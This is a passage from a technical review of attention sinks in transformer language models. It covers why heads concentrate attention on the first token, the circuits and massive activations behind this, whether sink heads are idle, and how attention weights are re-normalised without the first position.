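If the constraint causes sinks, models without it should have few of them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tests this by training small language models, with about 60 million parameters excluding word embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. It counts a head as having a sink if the head's average attention weight on the first token is above 0.3. Some models use a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores.

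| Function | Do the weights sum to one? | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the row's sum | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

In the control in the last row, the researchers normalised the sigmoid weights and sinks returned, so normalisation matters rather than some other property of the softmax. To measure sinks in the unnormalised model, they divided its weights by their sum after training. The result also held for models with a billion parameters, where 45.11% of heads had a sink with softmax and 2.46% with the unnormalised sigmoid. The loss was slightly worse without normalisation, at 3.10 against 3.07.

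In another experiment, the researchers gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token, with its value vector fixed at zero. The first token then stopped being a sink, and 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key instead. When they replaced the zero vector with a fixed vector of length 20, only 1.51% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and 25.88% had one on the first token again. Heads evidently put their sink on a position that adds little to their output, or whose effect the model can control.

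*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides evidence from Mistral-7B, a model already in use, where about 60% of attention goes to sinks. In the layers tested, spreading a head's sink weight equally over the 64 most recent tokens did more damage than setting the head's output to zero, so these heads did better writing nothing than writing an arbitrary mixture of recent tokens.

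### Slower mixing in deep models

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks, which let many heads write very little, are useful because they slow the mixing of information between positions. Every attention layer adds a weighted average of earlier positions to each position. Over many layers, this averaging can make the vectors at different positions so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart.

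Their argument starts from how much the final vector at position i can change when the input at position j changes slightly. They derive an upper bound:

‖∂x_i(final) / ∂x_j(input)‖ ≤ C^L · (sum over all paths from j to i of the product of the weights along the path)

L is the number of layers, and C is a constant that depends on the model's matrices and MLP layers. The weights in each step are summed over the layer's heads, with an extra term for information that stays in place. In a model with one head per layer and a first-token weight of 0.8 everywhere, the other tokens share the remaining 0.2. A path that moves between tokens twice then contributes at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Paths through the first token add nothing, because that token never receives information from the others. This is only an upper bound, and its derivation ignores how the change affects the attention weights.

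To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare, changed "greatest" to "best", and compared the model's vectors before and after the change. They did this with and without a BOS token at the start. Without the BOS token, the change spread much more strongly to other positions and layers, and the attention patterns became smoother.

This fits their explanation, but removing the BOS token may also break the model. In small models that they trained with a BOS token always at the start of the input, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model that predicts text this badly may be unusually sensitive to small changes for other reasons.

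Their explanation also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, and the evidence for this prediction is better. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 tokens and generally became more common as the length increased, while the validation losses were similar.

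Larger models should have stronger sinks too. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average attention weight on the first token above 0.8 was 45.97% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 73.49% for 70 billion and 78.29% for 405 billion. The paper's introduction describes the last figure as almost 80% of the attention, but it is a share of heads.

The trend with size is less clear in other models. "When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models" compared five model families and found that sinks became more common with size only in Pythia. It used the lower threshold of 0.3, at which 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B already count as having a sink, so it could have missed an increase like the one in Llama 3.1. Larger models also differ in ways other than depth. For example, they have more heads, and if those heads have narrower functions, each would be needed less often.

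Súkeník and colleagues examined whether spreading attention more widely makes vectors more alike. In theory, a head's value and output matrices can counteract the averaging, but this was rare in the pretrained models they measured. Replacing the actual attention patterns with uniform ones made the vectors considerably more similar.

### How the two explanations fit together

The sum-to-one explanation is about what a single head can do with a row of weights, and the mixing explanation is about why a deep model benefits when many heads write little. They can both be true, and a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B illustrates both. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token, which makes it write little and mix little.

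Neither explanation covers all the results. A row must sum to one whatever its length, so the constraint alone doesn't explain why sinks were so rare in language models trained on 128 tokens. Short sequences don't prevent sinks, since Ran-Milo's models developed them on 16 tokens, in a task that required many zero outputs. Perhaps language models need fewer zero outputs when there is less text to mix. The mixing explanation doesn't account for sinks in one-layer models, where mixing happens only once.

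The need to limit mixing also does not explain why tokens attend to the first token instead of to themselves, since attending to themselves would keep information from moving between positions too. Súkeník and colleagues propose that a sink is easier to learn. Training often penalises large weights. In a simplified case with n tokens whose vectors are all at right angles, the penalty on the required QK matrix is proportional to √n if every token attends to the first, and to n if every token attends to itself. For 100 tokens, that is 10 compared with 100.

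"When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models" provides some evidence for this. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 18.18% to 41.08%. But 15.20% of heads had a sink even with no penalty, so the penalty can't be the only reason. Attending to the current token also isn't a good substitute when a head should write nothing, because the head still writes something unless that token's value vector is zero.

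Sinks may have other uses as well. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied transformers that process images and have no causal mask. Some sinks had very short value vectors and acted as no-ops. Others had value vectors of ordinary length, and heads used them to add nearly the same vector at every position. In a language model, a BOS token at position 0 can't gather information from the text, so heads could use it to broadcast only a constant. (Whether its value vector is short enough for a true no-op is the subject of a later section.)

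### Why the first position is convenient

The causal mask lets every later token attend to position 0, so a single sink there can serve the whole text. Lee (2025) also points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that the first token never takes in information from other tokens. If it is a BOS token, its vector is therefore the same in every text, and the model can learn to rely on that.

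The first token may stand out even before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) shows that in a randomly initialised model, attention roughly averages all the tokens so far. An average of ten independent vectors has a tenth of the variance of a single vector, but the first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps its full variance. The paper hypothesises that training then turns this unusual token into the sink.

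Changing the mask changes where sinks appear. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained small attention networks on data that favoured no position. The sink formed on the first token under a causal mask, and sinks formed on each of the first few tokens under a mask that let those tokens all attend to one another. Diffusion language models have no causal mask and produce text by filling in blanks over several steps. According to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), sinks tend to move between steps in two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, but mostly stay in place in a third, MMaDA-8B.

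Being visible to later tokens isn't enough to make a token a sink, though. "When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models" also trained models in which each token could attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. When the first token was outside that range, the earliest token still visible usually didn't become a sink.

A causal mask doesn't force the sink onto the first position either. When the same token always appeared at the second or third position during training, the sink formed on that token instead. When the first two positions held random tokens, 14.08% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 1.98% on the first.

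## What inside the model directs attention to the first position?

In GPT-2 small, heads attend to the first position because of a vector that the model learned for position 0. Llama models have no such vector, and their heads attend to the first position because the causal mask makes the first token attend only to itself. In both cases, an early MLP layer turns what distinguishes position 0 into a few extremely large values in the residual stream, and these values raise the position's attention score in most later heads.

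### A boost that every token gives

GPT-2 has two parts that the simplified head described earlier lacks. It adds a learned position encoding p_i to each token's vector before the first layer. Its heads also add constant vectors, called biases, to their queries and keys:

q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and k_j = W_K x_j + b_K

The dot product of the query and the key then has four terms:

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i) · b_K + b_Q · (W_K x_j) + b_Q · b_K

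The two terms with b_K are the same for every j, so they have no effect on the weights. That leaves the match between the two tokens, (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j), and

Δ_j = b_Q · (W_K x_j)

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to Δ_j, a term in the attention score for position j. Δ_j contains x_j but not x_i, so it adds the same amount to that score whichever token is attending. In most layers, the term for the first position, Δ_0, is much larger than the term for any other position.

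For example, suppose the scores are equal except that the boost adds 5 more points to position 0 than to the others. The exponential of 5 is about 148, so the last token of a 40-token text gives the first token 148 / (148 + 39) = 0.79 of its attention. A head can still attend elsewhere, but only to a token that matches the query well enough to overcome those 5 points.

### How GPT-2 makes the boost so large

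The process starts in the first layer, where the MLP transforms p_0, the encoding of position 0. Ran-Milo and colleagues approximate the result as p_0 + MLP(p_0). Most of its 768 coordinates are close to zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 have extreme values, called massive activations, that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

This approximation ignores the token at position 0, which could matter because an MLP is not linear. To check this, the researchers ran real tokens through the MLP with and without the position encoding. At position 0, the difference between the two outputs had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the approximation. The median similarity was 0.76 when they included the first layer's attention and normalisation, so the approximation is good but not exact.

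The key projection W_K and the query bias then pick out the same coordinates. The boost can also be written as

Δ_j = (W_Kᵀ b_Q) · x_j

Each head therefore has one fixed vector, W_Kᵀ b_Q, that determines how much each coordinate of x_j adds to the boost. In almost all layers, this vector's entries are largest at the coordinates with the massive activations, so large entries multiply large activations. The signs also favour position 0. The encoding of position 0 produces a key that points in a similar direction to the query bias, while the keys from other positions' encodings mostly point away from that bias.

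To test this account, the researchers altered GPT-2 small while it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, maths problems and code. They measured the average first-token weight in the second half of each text, leaving out the first three layers and the last layer, where sinks are weaker.

| Change to the model | Average first-token weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
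| Replace the encoding of position 0 with that of position 1 | 0.017 |
| Set the BOS token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the part of W_K that reads the three massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero the part of W_K that reads three random coordinates | 0.563 |

An even spread of attention would give the first token about 0.034. Replacing the first token's position encoding removes the sink, while erasing the BOS token's embedding makes almost no difference. In GPT-2, then, the sink depends on position rather than on the identity of the BOS token. The causal mask isn't enough to produce the sink by itself, because the sink disappears when the encoding is replaced even though the first token still attends only to itself.

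Two more tests show that later heads respond to the position encoding as transformed by the first MLP. Swapping the transformed encodings of positions 0 and 1 in that MLP's output lowered the attention weight on the first token to 0.035, while swapping the raw encodings at the same point left it at 0.557.

Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Without query biases, the first-token weight is still about seven times what it would be if attention were spread evenly, so something else must contribute. Many other models have no query biases but have strong sinks.

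### Massive activations in other models

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as having massive activations if its largest activation exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. These activations usually occur in a few fixed coordinates, at the first token and sometimes at others, such as full stops. Attention in later layers concentrates on those tokens.

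The values hardly vary between texts, so the model can use them as constants. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero in Llama-2-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,977, but setting them to their average left it at 5.13. Falcon-2-11B depends on them less, and setting them to zero raised its perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28.

Massive activations also affect how much information about the token itself reaches a head. Models normalise each vector before an attention or MLP layer, rescaling it to a standard size. If three coordinates are enormous, they take up most of the rescaled vector, and the other coordinates become very small.

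Attention sinks can form without massive activations. Owen and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, replacing its normalisation layers with a different function. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly.

### Models without learned positions

Llama models use rotary encodings, which affect queries and keys but add nothing to the residual stream. The models also have no query biases, so they can't use GPT-2's circuit. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that takes two layers.

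It starts from the causal mask. Because the first token attends only to itself, its attention output isn't an average and tends to be longer than later tokens' outputs. In a simplified model where every value vector has length 1 and any two have an average dot product of α², the expected squared length of the average is

α² + (1 − α²) · Σ_j a_ij²

The sum is 1 at position 0 and 0.1 for a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens. If α² is 0.5, the squared lengths are 1 and 0.55. In the first layer of Llama 3.1-8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.82 at position 1 and 0.61 at position 32.

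The MLP layers then amplify the unaveraged output into a very long vector. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token, this vector still pointed in nearly the same direction after two layers, whatever the first word was.

The small gap between 0.87 and 0.82 suggests that length is not the main signal. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested this in Llama-2-7B by changing the attention output o at position 10. Multiplying o by a constant did not create a sink. Increasing its distance from the average value vector μ did:

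o′ = μ + λ(o − μ), with λ greater than 1

So the output's distance from a typical output is what matters. Li and colleagues also found an MLP neuron that responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. This neuron writes mainly to a few coordinates, producing the massive activations.

They also created a sink at position 10 by preventing the token there from attending to earlier ones. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) did the same to the sixteenth token in five models with rotary encodings. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads with a sink on that token (an average attention weight above 0.3) rose from 0.1% to 74%. It rose to between 47% and 84% in three other models, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Blocking this attention in just the first few layers had at least 90% of the full effect. But changing the first token's rotary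 position did not substantially weaken its sink in any of the models.

Text that repeats a single token provides a further check. The average of identical value vectors is that same vector, so every position should look like the first. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations did appear at every position of such texts, and none of the five models had a sink at the first position on them.

It is less clear what replaces the query bias in these models. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that W_Q could produce a similar constant from a feature that all tokens share, but they did not test this.

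### What happens without a BOS token

Peng and colleagues ran several models with and without a BOS token at the start and counted the heads with a sink at position 0, again using a threshold of 0.3. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B. (The figures for single layers follow from the averages they report over successive ranges of layers.)

| Layer | Heads with a sink, with BOS | Heads with a sink, without BOS |
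|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 31 | 95% | 95% |

The model can detect the BOS token immediately, but without that token it needs two layers to form a sink at the first word. From layer 2 onwards, the BOS token makes almost no difference. The two smaller Llama models tested show the same pattern.

In Mistral-7B, by contrast, removing the BOS token reduced the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%, and the sink did not return in later layers. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training in which each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the first token was often outside that window. They did not test this explanation by training a model that way.

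Moving the BOS token tests whether sinks follow the first position or the token itself. When Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the sixteenth token, 89% of heads in Llama-3.2-3B had a sink on the new first token and 43% had one on the BOS token. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 17% and 64%. Other special tokens can also attract attention. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that an end-of-sequence token inserted later in a text became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of tests on models with ordinary attention.

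How much a model relies on the BOS token probably depends on whether that token was always first during training. Barbero and colleagues compared small models trained in different ways. When the BOS token had always been at position 0, removing it lowered the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05%. When it had marked the start of each document but training texts could begin mid-document, removing it lowered the share only from 83% to 50%. In a model trained without a BOS token, 65% of heads had a sink on whatever token came first.

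A BOS token may also help a sink form sooner. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters, with and without a BOS token. After 20 billion tokens of training, 36% of heads had a sink in the model with a BOS token, compared with 10% in the model without. After 100 billion tokens, the shares were 77% and 80%.

### Adding a BOS token when collecting patterns

Without a BOS token, the first word of a text may become the sink. Suppose a researcher runs "Mary waved back" without one and sees a head attend strongly to "Mary". The head might be responding to a name, or it might attend to any word in that position. Placing "Mary" later in the text would help distinguish the two. The massive activation can also obscure the information that the first word is "Mary", so later heads that would normally use the name may fail to.

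TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default, even for models that never had one in training. Its documentation, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig*, says that heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information from the token there. It says the default seems to give better results but reports no measurements. For GPT-2, the library uses the model's end-of-text marker, and the TransformerLens tutorial notes that this often makes the model's behaviour more stable. The GPT-2 circuit forms the sink at position 0 whatever token is there, which helps explain why an unfamiliar token works.

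Omitting the BOS token mainly changes the sinks in the first two layers of Llama 3.1-8B, but in Mistral-7B it changes them almost everywhere. Owen and colleagues found that without the token, Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models had no massive activations, and all the Gemma models they tested predicted text less well. Attention patterns collected with and without the token may therefore not be comparable, so researchers should report whether they included it.

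The default can also cause mistakes. It applies only when the input is text, so researchers who supply token numbers have to add the BOS token themselves. It also moves every word one position to the right, which can cause off-by-one errors. For this reason, a note in the library's source code, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), advises turning it off when tokenizing a fragment of a longer prompt. A researcher who reads the wrong column could mistake an induction head for a duplicate-token head.

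## Is a head that attends to the first token doing nothing?

When a head gives the first token nearly all of its attention from some position in the text, it usually writes very little at that position, but it may be active elsewhere. Some heads are inactive on one kind of text and active on another, some seem inactive on almost all text, and some attend to the first token because they use the vector there. On a heat map of a single text, all three kinds show a bright first column with little to its right.

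### Short value vectors

The size of the output depends on the first token's value vector as well as its weight. Suppose the remaining weight is at most δ, the first token's value vector is no longer than ε, and no other value vector is longer than V. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, point out that the head's weighted sum of value vectors, r_i, then satisfies

‖r_i‖ ≤ ε + δV

With ε = 0.1, V = 5 and a first-token weight of 0.95, the sum can't be longer than 0.35. With a weight of 0.6 it could be as long as 2.1, so a fairly large first-token weight doesn't guarantee that the sum is short.

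In several language models, the first token's value vector is short. Liu and colleagues found that the BOS token's value vector has a length close to zero across the layers of models such as Llama-3.1-8B, while other tokens' vectors are much longer. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues measured the vector after multiplication by W_O in a replication of GPT-2 medium. In the median head, the average vector for other tokens was 19.4 times as long as the BOS token's. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, whichever token is currently the sink has the shortest value vector.

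Training may produce the first token's short value vector and large attention weight together. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes a feedback loop. When a head cannot improve the prediction, attending to ordinary tokens makes the prediction worse, so training shifts weight towards a token with a short value vector. The more weight that token gets, the more its value vector disturbs the prediction, so training shortens the vector further. The paper proves a version of each step for a simplified one-layer model. Checkpoints of OLMo-7B are consistent with this loop. On a short test text, attention in layer 24 to the first token and the full stops quickly rose above 90%, and the value vectors of those tokens shrank between training steps 10,000 and 100,000.

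### Idle on one text, active on another

Guo and colleagues designed a small task in which a head is useful only at some positions. Most characters are drawn with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous character. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. A one-layer model with a single head learned to attend to the preceding character at the triggers and to the BOS token everywhere else. Zeroing the head's output ruined the model's predictions of the copied characters but left its other predictions as good as before.

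In Llama 2-7B, head L16H25 attends strongly to the first token on passages from Wikipedia but not on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero raised the model's loss considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia text. A researcher who had tested only on Wikipedia would have concluded that the head does nothing.

In their 2024 paper, Gurnee and colleagues also identified MLP neurons that can switch heads off. When a neuron adds its output vector w to the residual stream, it changes a later head's query by W_Q w. It therefore changes the BOS token's score in proportion to

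(W_Q w) · k_0

where k_0 is the BOS token's key. A neuron for which this number is large and positive raises the head's first-token weight whenever it is active. For example, deleting the contribution of neuron 3594 in layer 4 from the input of L5H0 lowered that head's attention to the BOS token and made its output longer. The paper gives only a handful of such examples, so it is unclear how much of the switching these neurons explain.

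In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) later zeroed many heads at once, choosing them separately for each text. They compared 12 scores for detecting idle heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, zeroing the heads each score picked while the model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Picking heads by first-token weight let them zero an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model let them zero 12.2%.

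The second figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of 11 scores. But one of those scores, the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, ranked in the top three for 13 of the 14 models. Measuring a head's output is evidently a better way to find idle heads than looking at the first column of the attention pattern.

The difference was largest in the OLMo-2 models. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the first-token threshold to 0.077. The other 85% of heads therefore gave the first token less than 8% of their attention, so many idle heads in this model must have small outputs for some other reason. Selecting heads by first-token weight also picked out mostly later layers on MMLU, but many heads in early layers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

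This may be because a head can have more than one sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) estimates how active a head is from its attention weight on the first token, but acknowledges that punctuation can act as a local sink. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the first token and 0.6 to a nearby comma may be as idle as one that gives 0.9 to the first token.

Heads can also switch on and off within a text. Liu and colleagues' SinkRouter speeds up text generation by predicting, at each new token, which groups of heads will attend mostly to the BOS token. It replaces those groups' outputs with zeros, so the model doesn't have to load their stored keys and values. Skipping these groups kept accuracy competitive on long-text benchmarks and made generation up to 2.03 times as fast with a context of about 512,000 tokens.

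### Idle on nearly every text

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom et al., 2026) ablated single heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and compared the MMLU accuracy after each ablation with the head's average first-token weight. Ablating a head with a high first-token weight consistently left accuracy close to its original level. Ablating a head with a low weight had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. The drops were clearest in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads, while the other two models have more than 1,000 each.

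The heads with high first-token weights were mostly in the deeper layers. Early layers fit the pattern less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers had high first-token weights, but ablating their heads occasionally lowered accuracy.

Zero ablation removes both the constant and the varying part of a head's output. Accuracy hardly changed when any one of these heads was ablated, so the model apparently needed neither part of that head's output. But other heads may have compensated, and many heads with low first-token weights could also be removed individually with little effect on accuracy.

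Removing many heads together is a harder test. Sok and colleagues pruned the heads with the highest first-token weights and measured both MMLU accuracy and perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Pruning ratio | MMLU accuracy, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.597, 0.594 | 10.21, 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.701, 0.690 | 17.31, 19.87 |
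| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.741, 0.711 | 10.18, 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.653, 0.524 | 7.71, 20.55 |

Pruning heads by first-token weight preserved accuracy on multiple-choice tests better, on average, than two existing pruning methods, so first-token weight is a useful guide to which heads to remove first. But perplexity rose in every model, reaching 2.7 times its original value in Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned heads as a group evidently helped to predict ordinary text. Sok and colleagues measured the first-token weights on MMLU questions, so they may have pruned heads like L16H25, which are idle on one kind of text and needed on another.

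Schallon (2026) objects to calling such heads redundant in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*. In four BLOOM language models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, 31% to 44% of heads had collapsed, which mostly means that they gave the BOS token more than half of their attention. Schallon attributes the collapse to ALiBi, BLOOM's method of representing position. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, and the size of this penalty differs from head to head.

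The collapsed heads were mostly high-numbered, such as heads 9 to 15 in models with 16 heads per layer. These heads have the mildest penalties by the paper's own figures, although Schallon writes that they have the steepest. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty subtracts 70.7 from the score in head 0 and only 0.39 in head 15. A more likely explanation is that heads with steep penalties can't use the first token as a sink, because it soon becomes too distant. ALiBi may therefore determine which heads can develop a sink without causing them to develop one.

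Schallon then tried to revive the collapsed heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model by giving them new random values for W_Q, W_K and W_V, setting their part of W_O to zero, and training only those heads. Schallon classed 242 of the 384 heads as healthy before this and 379 after. Training the collapsed heads without resetting them revived none.

It is less clear that the model benefited. Perplexity on the training text fell from 16.99 to 15.10, but on 12 varied prompts it rose from 21.45 to 28.76. When Schallon trained the heads on general web text instead, perplexity on unseen web text fell from 32.42 to 29.30, but perplexity on the 12 prompts again got worse. Training an equal number of parameters in healthy heads might have produced similar gains. When Schallon also reset a group of 18 heads, 14 of them healthy, perplexity on the training text briefly fell further, to 12.70.

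Schallon accepts that removing collapsed heads from the trained model does little harm, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Sok and colleagues measured what the heads contribute now, while Schallon is concerned with what they could contribute after more training. The BLOOM experiment is good evidence that these heads can learn to attend to other tokens, but weak evidence that their inactivity made the original model worse.

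### Heads that read from the sink

Fesser and colleagues use two measurements to distinguish a no-op sink from what they call a broadcast sink, whose vector a head adds at many positions. One is the length of the sink's value vector, v_s, measured after multiplication by W_O. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − δ, its output is no longer than ρ, and no token's vector is longer than V. The other tokens can contribute at most δV, so the sink's own contribution can't be longer than ρ + δV. That contribution is at least (1 − δ)‖v_s‖, which gives

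‖v_s‖ ≤ (ρ + δV) / (1 − δ)

For example, if the weight is 0.95, the output has length 0.1 and V is 5, the sink's vector can't be longer than about 0.37. If the vector is much longer than that, the head's output can't be close to zero, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel the sink's contribution.

The other measurement is how much the output varies between positions. If a head attends almost entirely to a sink whose vector v_s has ordinary length, its output at every position is roughly a multiple of v_s, so the matrix with these outputs as rows is nearly rank one. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which equals 1 when all rows are multiples of one vector. A no-op head's output can also be close to rank one, so researchers need both measurements to identify a broadcast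 sink.

To check the measurements, the researchers trained a two-layer model to add information from one token to every position. The layer that did this had a stable rank of about one, and the source token's value vector was about as long as those of the other tokens.

All of their evidence from pretrained models comes from vision transformers, not language models. In DINOv2-G, one group of sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had vectors of ordinary length and outputs close to rank one. The researchers then altered the sinks and measured how much the model's final representation of the image changed:

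| Change | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Small effect | Large effect |
| Use the sink's vector from another image | Small effect | Fairly small effect |
| Use an ordinary token's vector | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

Removing attention to a no-op sink is probably disruptive because the head must then give the weight to other tokens, whose vectors are longer. For broadcast sinks, a vector from another image worked much better than one from an ordinary token. Even these heads therefore seem to add largely the same vector whatever the image shows. (*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) applies similar checks of value length and contribution to a model that controls robots.)

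### What the first token supplies in a language model

Zhu and colleagues measured the BOS token's vector in two unmodified vision-language models and found it nearly the same for every input, as the causal mask implies. A head can therefore get little more than a constant from that token.

Even if the first token's value vector is short and constant, it can matter when its attention weight is large. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sinks tend to point away from those of meaningful tokens. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a first-token vector of length 0.5, and 0.2 to a word whose vector has length 5 and points the opposite way. The word contributes 1, and the first token cancels 0.4 of it. The paper concludes that sinks actively suppress weak contributions from other tokens, after an experiment that zeroed the first token's value vector in layers 2 to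 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This refines the no-op explanation more than it contradicts it, because the sink still helps the head write less.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that the sink's value vector is a signal that organises the model's representations. They ablated heads in Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video, audio and text. Two of these heads, L15H3 and L24H10, gave sinks similar average weights (0.76 and 0.78), but removing L15H3 raised accuracy on one part of a test for audio-visual hallucinations by 0.88 percentage points, while removing L24H10 lowered it by 3.43.

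This is a good counterexample to the idea that a head with a strong sink must be redundant. But it doesn't show that L24H10 is useful because of the sink's vector, since the head still gives more than a fifth of its attention to other tokens. Yoo and colleagues also let the sinks take in information from the rest of the input, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues got larger gains by letting the BOS token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer, which they chose separately for each model and test. They could then identify which of 500 inputs the token's vector came from, with up to 68% accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four text benchmarks rose from 56.2 to 60.9. Later layers can therefore use information at the first position if the model is changed to put it there, but this is not evidence that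 the BOS token carries any in an unmodified model.

When a head in a language model gives the first token a weight close to one, the best first guess is that the head is doing nothing, because the first token's value vector is short and ablating a single such head has only mild effects. The guess is much less safe at a weight of 0.7, where the other tokens can still contribute a good deal. If zeroing such a head harms performance, mean ablation can help show whether the model relied on a constant output from the head or on information from other tokens.

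## How are attention weights re-normalised without the first token?

Researchers delete the first token's column from an attention pattern and divide each row by the sum of its remaining weights, so that the row sums to one again. This shows how a head divides its attention among the other tokens, but not how much attention they received in total. Two heads with the same re-normalised pattern can therefore differ greatly in how much they add to the residual stream.

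### The formula

For every position j from 1 on, the re-normalised weight is

r_ij = a_ij / (1 − a_i0)

(With two indices, r_ij is a weight. It is not the vector r_i, which stood earlier for a head's weighted sum of value vectors.)

Both parts of the fraction come from the same softmax. If Z_i is the sum of all the exponentials in row i, then a_ij is exp(s_ij) / Z_i and the remaining weight 1 − a_i0 is (Z_i − exp(s_i0)) / Z_i. Z_i cancels in the division, which leaves

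r_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))

The re-normalised weights are a softmax over every score except the first. Re-normalising a row after the model has run therefore gives the same numbers as masking the first token before the softmax, as long as the other scores stay the same.

In the example "Mary waved back", the scores for "back" were 4, 2, 1 and 0. Without the BOS token, the exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 11.1, so the re-normalised weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each is 5.9 times the original weight, so the ratios between them don't change, and "Mary" still gets 2.7 times as much attention as "waved".

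The factor differs between rows, however. It is 2 when the first-token weight is 0.5 and 100 when that weight is 0.99, so a cell that was much fainter than a cell in another row can end up brighter.

The same algebra works for any set of tokens. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (*WISH*, 2026) look for the heads that help a vision-language model choose a word. They estimate how much the word's score would fall if a head could not attend to the image. Blocking the image tokens divides all the other weights by one minus the total weight on the image, and their estimate has the same denominator.

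Row 0 of an attention pattern has no re-normalised weights, because the first token attends only to itself. In row 1 only the current token is left, so its re-normalised weight is always 1, whatever the head does. On short texts, this can noticeably raise a head's score for attending to the current token.

Rounding can also cause errors if the remaining weight is calculated by subtracting the first token's weight from 1. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format with about two or three significant digits, in which 0.999 rounds to 1, so the subtraction gives zero. Adding up the other weights in the row avoids this because small numbers keep their precision.

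### Mixture and strength

The formula also splits the head's weighted sum of value vectors into two terms:

a_i0 v_0 + (1 − a_i0) · (r_i1 v_1 + … + r_ii v_i)

The re-normalised weights determine the mixture of the other tokens' value vectors, and the remaining weight determines how strongly the head adds that mixture. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* treats v_0 as zero, which removes the first term, and describes the remaining weight as an implicit gate. It can be written as

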